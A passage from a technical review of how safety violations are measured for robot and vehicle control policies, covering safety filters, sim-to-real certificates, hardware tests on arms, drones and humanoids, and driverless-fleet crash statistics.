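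Kushwaha and Biron's formula suggests that the condition is hard to satisfy once a robot is far inside the unsafe region, although they argue that it becomes trivially easy. From $h=-7.8$, the lowest value reported for Walker, the robot would have to return almost to the region's edge in a single step. It is more likely that no available action could do this and the filter had to use slack. In either case, engineers can calculate the margin before training, and a large value is an early sign that the filter will not work.

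### When no admissible action exists

Rahmadiansah isolated the effect of actuator limits. A simulated quadrotor followed a path at a fixed altitude through the safety zones of three obstacles, with a filter that limited how quickly it could approach each one. Without the filter, an accurate controller followed the path into the zones.

| Acceleration limit | Recorded moments with no admissible action | Smallest clearance | Typical tracking error |
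|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 352 | −1.415 m | 0.397 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m | 0.826 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m | 0.786 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m | 0.748 m |

Without a filter, the smallest clearance in a run with an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s² was −1.421 metres. The filter prevented every violation at a limit of 0.75 m/s², but it made almost no difference at the lowest limit. When it found no admissible action, the software applied the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit, and the drone flew through an obstacle. A filter that prevents every violation in simulation can therefore become almost useless if the physical drone has somewhat less thrust to spare, for example because of a heavy payload.

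The unsafe run also had the smallest tracking error in the table because the drone did not make the detours that safety required. With an acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², raising the speed of the path from 0.6 to 1.6 times its normal value caused no violations, but the tracking error rose from 0.618 to 0.950 metres and the control effort more than quadrupled.

Rahmadiansah points out that a clearance of 0.001 metres leaves little room for sensing errors or delays, but this clearance is on top of a built-in safety distance of 45 cm. A position error of 1 cm on a physical drone could therefore break the formal constraint and count as a violation even though the drone is nowhere near a collision.

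### Bounding the cost of an unfamiliar system

Some methods are meant to show, before or during deployment, that a policy trained in simulation will be safe enough. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different masses, motors and friction. A second network, the encoder, uses recent transitions to summarise the current version as a short list of numbers (a latent embedding), which the policy uses to adapt its behaviour.

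If the estimated embedding is wrong, the policy may behave as if it were controlling a different system. Han and Feng prove that the expected discounted cost $J_c$ then satisfies

$$J_c\le d+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $d$ is the budget, $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error of the embedding after $N$ transitions in the new system, and $L_c$ limits how quickly the cost can change with the embedding. With $d=10$, $L_c=4$ and an error of 0.5, the bound is 12. As the robot gathers experience, the error shrinks and the bound approaches the budget. To offset the extra cost early on, the policy starts cautiously, by planning for the worse part of its predicted cost distribution, and relaxes later.

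The test used Safety Gym's harder goal task, with altered simulators in place of real hardware and a cost budget of 10. The full method had an average cost of 8.86, compared with 10.12 without the extra caution. A policy trained in a single version of the simulator had a cost of 29.62.

The bound holds only if the new system falls within the range of training simulators and the trained policy already meets the budget throughout that range. Han and Feng also have to estimate $L_c$ and $\epsilon(N)$ from simulations, and they use the medians, which about half of the simulated systems would exceed.

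The driving experiment tests conditions that the theorem does not cover. In training, the brakes had between 50% and 100% of their default force, but in the deployment tests they had only 20% to 50%. For a car of the default mass, the weakest brakes in training gave a deceleration of 9 m/s², enough to stop from 15 m/s in about 12.5 metres. The weakest in deployment gave 3.6 m/s², which requires about 31 metres. The method's average cost was 16.8, still within the budget of 20. This result is encouraging, but the bound does not explain it.

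### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy. Its method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real system. It uses the baseline's recorded episodes to estimate the cost of a new policy before the new policy controls anything.

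If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to choose a recorded action, that action counts double. Multiplying these ratios along an episode gives a weight $w_t$ for each step, and the estimate for the episode is

$$X=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,w_t\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the recorded cost and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Averaged over many baseline episodes, $X$ approaches the candidate's expected discounted cost.

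Dejavu checks the result repeatedly as data arrives. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval would increase the chance of a false pass, so Dejavu uses a test based on betting. The test works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. The gambler gains coins after low-cost episodes and loses them after high-cost ones. If the true expected cost is at or above the limit, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 100 coins is at most 1%. A test with a permitted error of 1% therefore approves the candidate when the gambler reaches 100 coins.

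Dejavu divides a total error probability among all future tests. The experiments set a 10% limit on the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, including 2.5% for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. An inaccurate simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it tends to produce candidate policies that need more data to pass the tests or never pass them.

The "real" systems in these experiments were also simulators, with altered motor strength, mass and damping. In a navigation task, the motors also applied each command one step late. Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks over 20 seeds and achieved higher reward than SPiDR, a method that trains more cautiously where the predictions of simulated models differ.

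The guarantee assumes that the weights never exceed a fixed cap. On a running task, capping removed 20% of the total weight, which made candidates look safer than they were. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover these runs, although the deployed policies met the guarantee in separate evaluations.

Dejavu also used an average of 9.57 million steps of data per run on the running task. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need to run continuously for about five and a half days to collect this much.

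### What these certificates leave open

Both methods define safety as a limit on expected discounted cost, so neither rules out individual unsafe steps. In Dejavu's running task, the limit was 5 and the discount factor was 0.99. A policy that is unsafe on 5% of its steps, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of 5 and so counts as safe. A policy that crashed on the first step of every episode but had no more unsafe steps would also count as safe, with a discounted cost of 1.

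Lowering the limit makes the test much longer. According to Tangri and Calliess's formula, even a candidate with no costs would need an average of at least 425 baseline episodes to pass the first test with a limit of 5. With a limit of 0.1, equivalent to one unsafe step in 1,000, it would need at least 22,600. It could never pass with a limit of zero, because the upper confidence bound stays above zero for any finite amount of data.

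Engineers could make the certificate more relevant to a state-wise constraint by counting only the first unsafe step in a fixed-length episode and removing the discount. The certificate would then limit the probability that an episode contains any violation, as SCPO's constraint does. Because Dejavu assumes fixed dynamics, the certificate would hold only until the physical system changes, for example as its brakes wear.

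## Violations measured on physical robots and vehicles

A simulator can record every contact because it computes them. On a physical robot, a sensor or a person has to detect each violation, and each trial runs in real time. Hardware studies therefore tend to have far fewer trials than simulation studies, and they often define violations less exactly.

### The same tasks in simulation and on a physical arm

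ManiGuard, the household benchmark that checks simulated runs with temporal-logic monitors, allows a direct comparison between simulated and physical runs. Peng and colleagues ran three policies, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, on matched tasks in simulation and on a physical Franka robot arm. All three are robot foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned them on simulated demonstrations that completed the task safely.

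The experiments used two tasks. In the clutter task, the arm had to take an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In a shortened cabinet task, it had to open a drawer and keep the drawer's path clear. Each policy attempted each task in its original scene and in a changed one, where the target object looked different or the objects had moved. This gave twelve settings, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs.

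| Task and scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, physical | Violations, simulated | Violations, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
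| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Across the twelve settings, the correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success (completing the task without a violation). It was only 0.09 for violations, so a policy's simulated violation rate gave almost no information about its physical one.

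Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first half of that conclusion depends on ranking policies by safe success, which gives the same order in simulation and on hardware in all four combinations of task and scene. Much of what simulation predicted, though, was competence at the task. When policies are ranked by violations, only two of the six pairwise orderings from simulation held on the physical arm, and the order in the changed cabinet scene was completely reversed. GR00T N1.6 had the fewest physical violations in that scene but completed the task in only three of 30 runs.

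The clutter task is the most relevant to zero-violation claims. The three policies had 0 violations in 180 simulated runs and 57 in 180 physical runs. More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem. In the full benchmark, which covers many more clutter scenes, the same policies touched a relevant object in 2,318 simulated runs and never caused a violation. By the $3/n$ rule, that puts their simulated violation rate below about 0.13%, if the runs are independent, compared with 32% in the physical runs.

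Physical tests produced 53 clutter violations in 90 runs of the changed scene and 4 in 90 runs of the original. The same kinds of change caused none in simulation. The success rate would not have revealed these violations either. In the changed scene, π0.5 completed the physical task in 27 of 30 runs, a higher rate than in simulation, but 14 of those 27 successes were unsafe.

Simulated and physical totals can also be close by coincidence. In the original cabinet scene, the three policies together had 27 violations in simulation and 29 on hardware. But GR00T N1.6 went from 12 in simulation to 21 on hardware, while the other two policies had fewer on hardware than in simulation.

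The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and each task had one physical scene. The monitors need the simulator's internal state, so an operator judged the physical runs. A stricter or more lenient operator would have changed the counts. However, scoring alone is unlikely to explain the increase from 4 to 53, because an operator scored both sets of physical runs. The experiment can't separate the effects of physics, camera images and scoring on the remaining differences.

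### Safety through inaction

Before fine-tuning, the foundation models looked safe in simulation. Three off-the-shelf models avoided violations in 78–83% of runs, although they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues found that much of this apparent safety came from runs in which the arm never touched a relevant object. They call a run engaged if it includes such a contact, and split the violation rate into two factors:

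$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}).$$

| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, off the shelf | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0, off the shelf | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |

Fine-tuning made π0 somewhat safer among engaged runs, but the policy engaged so much more often that its total number of violations across all runs rose. Deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen requires the total, and comparing training methods requires the violation rate among engaged runs.

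ManiGuard tests robot foundation models, not state-wise safe reinforcement learning. Its policies learned by imitating demonstrations, with no cost signal or safety filter, so its results don't show that a filter with zero simulated violations would fail on hardware. Two of its lessons still apply to safe reinforcement learning. A simulator can predict task success well but violations badly, so evidence that it is realistic for one purpose does not validate its violation counts. Hardware tests also need to measure whether the robot attempts the task, because a robot can avoid violations by staying idle, both on hardware and in simulation.

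### Adding the simulator's uncertainty to the cost

There is less hardware evidence for methods that train safety into a policy. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on robotic manipulation, separating formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. It found limited evidence for safety mechanisms that act on the policy's choice of actions, and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact.

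One of the better-documented attempts concerns driving and walking. The usual way to prepare a policy for hardware is domain randomization, which trains it in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. The policy then has to meet its cost budget on average over those versions, although the real robot may behave worse than the average. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty wherever the versions disagree:

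$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state according to version $i$ of the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three versions predict that a car's next position will be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres along a track, and their predictions are otherwise identical. The variance is about 0.0067, so with $\lambda=45$ the step incurs an extra penalty of 0.3 even if no version predicts a collision. The policy learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome the simulator can't predict reliably.

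The penalty is justified because the real cost can exceed the average simulated cost by at most a multiple of the average difference between simulated and real dynamics. If the penalty is at least that large, a policy whose simulated cost plus penalty is within the budget will also meet the budget on the robot. Nobody can measure the difference in advance, so the penalty uses disagreement between simulators instead. This works only if the real dynamics are close to the simulated range. If every simulator omits the same effect, their disagreement can be small even though all of them are wrong.

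As and colleagues tested the method on two robots, running five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without entering three obstacle zones or leaving a rectangular arena. Each step inside an obstacle zone incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the obstacle cost reflects severity, with a step at 2 metres per second counting four times as much as one at 1 metre per second. However, the car's speed was derived from filtered motion-capture measurements of its position, so a brief peak at the moment of impact could be smoothed away.

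The Go1 followed commands to walk and turn. A step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint went beyond 75% of its limit in either direction. As and colleagues chose this constraint partly because the robot's joint sensors measure it reliably, without further estimation. The constraint is precautionary and doesn't measure damage, since a joint can pass the 75% mark without hitting anything.

SPiDR met its cost budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. As and colleagues plot the measured costs without listing the values, so readers can compare them with the budget but can't get an exact count of unsafe steps. The penalty did not make the robots idle, and the car performed its task better with it because the policies without it were faster and often overshot the goal. The Go1 finished every trial without falling,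 while policies from RAMU, a robust method trained in a single version of the simulator, followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the others.

As and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the car without the penalty but with smaller cost budgets in simulation, including zero. The cost on the real car fell but stayed above the limit. The training algorithm had not reached zero cost even in simulation, so this result doesn't show how a policy that did would have performed on the real car.

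SPiDR constrains cumulative cost to a budget and tunes $\lambda$ on the real robot, so its results are not evidence of zero violations. Engineers start with a large $\lambda$ and reduce it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without any hardware data, but later ones are meant to use most of the budget.

### A humanoid without its filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy in simulation with a control barrier function as a safety filter, and reduce the policy's reward whenever the filter corrects it. They then take the risk of removing the filter before moving the policy to a robot. They argue that noisy sensing makes a filter hard to run on a humanoid, so the policy should learn to propose safe actions by itself.

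A simulated navigation task shows why the reward matters. Each policy drove to a goal in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. This is an extreme case of the reliance on a filter that Yun and colleagues found in their drone policy. Most of the protection without a filter came from the reward. Adding the filter during training raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could be chance in a test of this size, and even the best policy failed in about one environment in fourteen. The gap was clearer with random disturbances to the motion, where success was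 91.7% with the filter in training and 87.6% without it.

Yang and colleagues then ran their policies without a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In the first test, an operator's commands would have steered the robot into obstacles, and it changed its velocity to avoid them. A depth camera located the obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders. In the second test, the robot climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with 14 cm steps, using only measurements of its joints and motion. It also climbed 30 cm steps, but when it ran a policy trained without the safety terms, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. Outdoors, it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs.

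These runs show that the behaviour can transfer to a physical humanoid, but they give little evidence of how often it fails, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials, falls or collisions there were. They do plot the barrier value $h$, the distance from the robot to the obstacle, over a run. If that value comes from the same camera that guides the robot, an error in the camera's estimate affects both the behaviour and the safety record. An independent measurement, such as motion capture or a contact sensor, would reveal the error.

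### Counting violations while a robot learns

Some robots learn on hardware, so their violations during training are physical too.

An early system for this setting came from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. It has two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation seems likely. A learned estimate of risk decides between them:

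$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

The cost $c_t$ is 1 when a violation occurs, and the violation ends the episode. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in three steps gives a risk of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, while one that is certain to happen in twenty steps gives a risk of only about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, the recovery policy would not yet intervene twenty steps before the violation, even though the robot might already be unable to avoid it.

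On a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used for research, the system learned to move around obstacles using images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that its ratio of task successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. This ratio is useful for comparing methods that all have violations, but it does not show how many violations occurred. Ten violations with 30 successes give the same ratio as 100 with 300.

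The task policy in this system also learns to depend on the recovery policy. When the recovery policy takes over, the software stores the result as if the task policy's own action had produced it. The task policy learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a rescue, and it gets no training on what would happen without one. The violation count therefore applies to the two policies together.

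Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address a weakness in the risk estimate, which can be confidently wrong in situations that the training data hardly covers. Their network also outputs how much evidence supports each estimate, and they calculate its uncertainty as

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The network outputs all three numbers, and $\nu$ represents the strength of the evidence. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=3$, the uncertainty is 0.1 for $\nu=5$ but 1 for $\nu=0.5$. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so the robot backs away from unfamiliar situations as well as recognisably dangerous ones.

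A physical Franka arm used this method to learn to insert a USB plug. On hardware, the method can detect a violation when the force exceeds a threshold, when the robot enters a forbidden region, or when a person marks a failure. Inserting a plug requires some force, so a rule against all contact would make the task impossible. The number of violations therefore depends on the force limit engineers choose. For example, a push of 15 newtons would violate a limit of 10 newtons but not one of 20.

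Across the physical task and two simulated ones, the method had the highest final success rate of those compared and 13–57% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning, but it still had at least 43% as many. Shithil and Liu state that they offer no formal guarantee of zero violations, because both the risk estimate and the recovery policy come from limited data.

Both systems also need examples of failure before online learning starts. Recovery RL learns from a small set of controlled violations, and SEVI learns from demonstrations of failures and of recoveries in which people steered the arm back from near-failures. A complete count would include any violations staged for these datasets and every time a person had to stop or reset the robot.

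### Short flights with small drones

Small drones are convenient for checking simulated results on hardware because laboratories can track them precisely and repair them cheaply. *safe-control-gym* (2021) provides simulated tasks for comparing conventional controllers with reinforcement learning, including one in which a quadrotor follows a path. It measures constraint satisfaction, tracking error, learning efficiency and robustness to disturbances, but only in simulation.

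A 2022 competition moved this kind of test onto hardware. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023) describes how entrants designed controllers in simulation that then had to guide a palm-sized Crazyflie drone through a series of gates to a target. The drone's mass, its motor response, the wind and the gate positions were all uncertain. The controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was less than half a metre away, so a drone flying at 1 metre per second had at most half a second to correct its course. Zero violations in a simulation that provides exact gate positions throughout would not show that a controller can avoid violations under these conditions.

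*Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) shows how small a careful hardware test can be. The same type of drone had to fly a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds under motion capture. Five versions of the controller flew five tests each, for a total of 25 flights and a little over six minutes in the air, or 9,375 control steps at 25 per second. A simulated training run of a million steps is more than a hundred times longer.

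The error in the safety filter's model was much larger on the real drone than in simulation. Even so, training with the filter improved the drone's return by a larger proportion in real flight than in simulation. This supports training with the filter, but it does not test a filter whose model is based only on the simulator, because Bejarano and colleagues fitted the model for the real flights to data from earlier real flights without certified actions. Anyone who repeats this approach on a larger drone has to make similar flights without certified actions first, and any violations in them belong in the total.

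### Cars, safety drivers and interventions

Violations on a road vehicle can have serious consequences, so researchers often keep part of the test virtual. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a driving policy with a model that estimates risk and a safety guard that can override the policy. The simulated tests, in random traffic on a three-lane road, measure collisions, average speed and how often the guard intervenes. The physical test connects a real car to a virtual world and records the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn.

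Driving a real car among virtual ones tests real steering and braking, two of the main sources of mismatch between simulation and reality. But the software knows exactly where the virtual cars are, so a result of zero violations would not cover errors in detecting traffic. A virtual collision also has no measured force.

Other researchers rely on people to prevent accidents. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses human driving and corrections to train an expert policy for rare dangers, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. Without such help, simulated agents often collided as soon as they explored the scenario. In the physical tests, a small ground vehicle with a laser scanner had to handle fixed obstacles and repeated encounters with moving ones.

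A human correction can prevent a collision and so keep it out of the count. Suppose a car completes 50 runs without a collision, but a safety driver takes over in five of them. The count of zero describes the car and driver together. Without the driver, the car might have crashed in zero to five of those runs, so its own violation rate in this sample is between 0% and 10%. Reporting only the collisions would hide this uncertainty. Replaying the five situations in a simulator could reduce it, if the simulator is accurate near collisions.

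### What driverless fleets count

Commercial driverless cars provide far more physical evidence than any of these experiments, but companies report it as crashes per mile, separated by severity, and compare the rates with those of human drivers. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

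These figures describe a complete driving system, with its own sensors, maps, software and operating rules, and do not test a state-wise reinforcement learning method. The claim is that injury crashes are rarer than with human drivers, not that they never happen. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without an injury crash, the $3/n$ rule would put its true rate below about one in 90 million miles. Twenty-five drone flights or ten walks with a robot dog can't support nearly as strong a claim.

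Crash rates can also miss violations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would leave these events out. Under a state-wise rule that a car must never enter a closed road, each car that entered the closure would have violated the rule from the moment it crossed the barrier.
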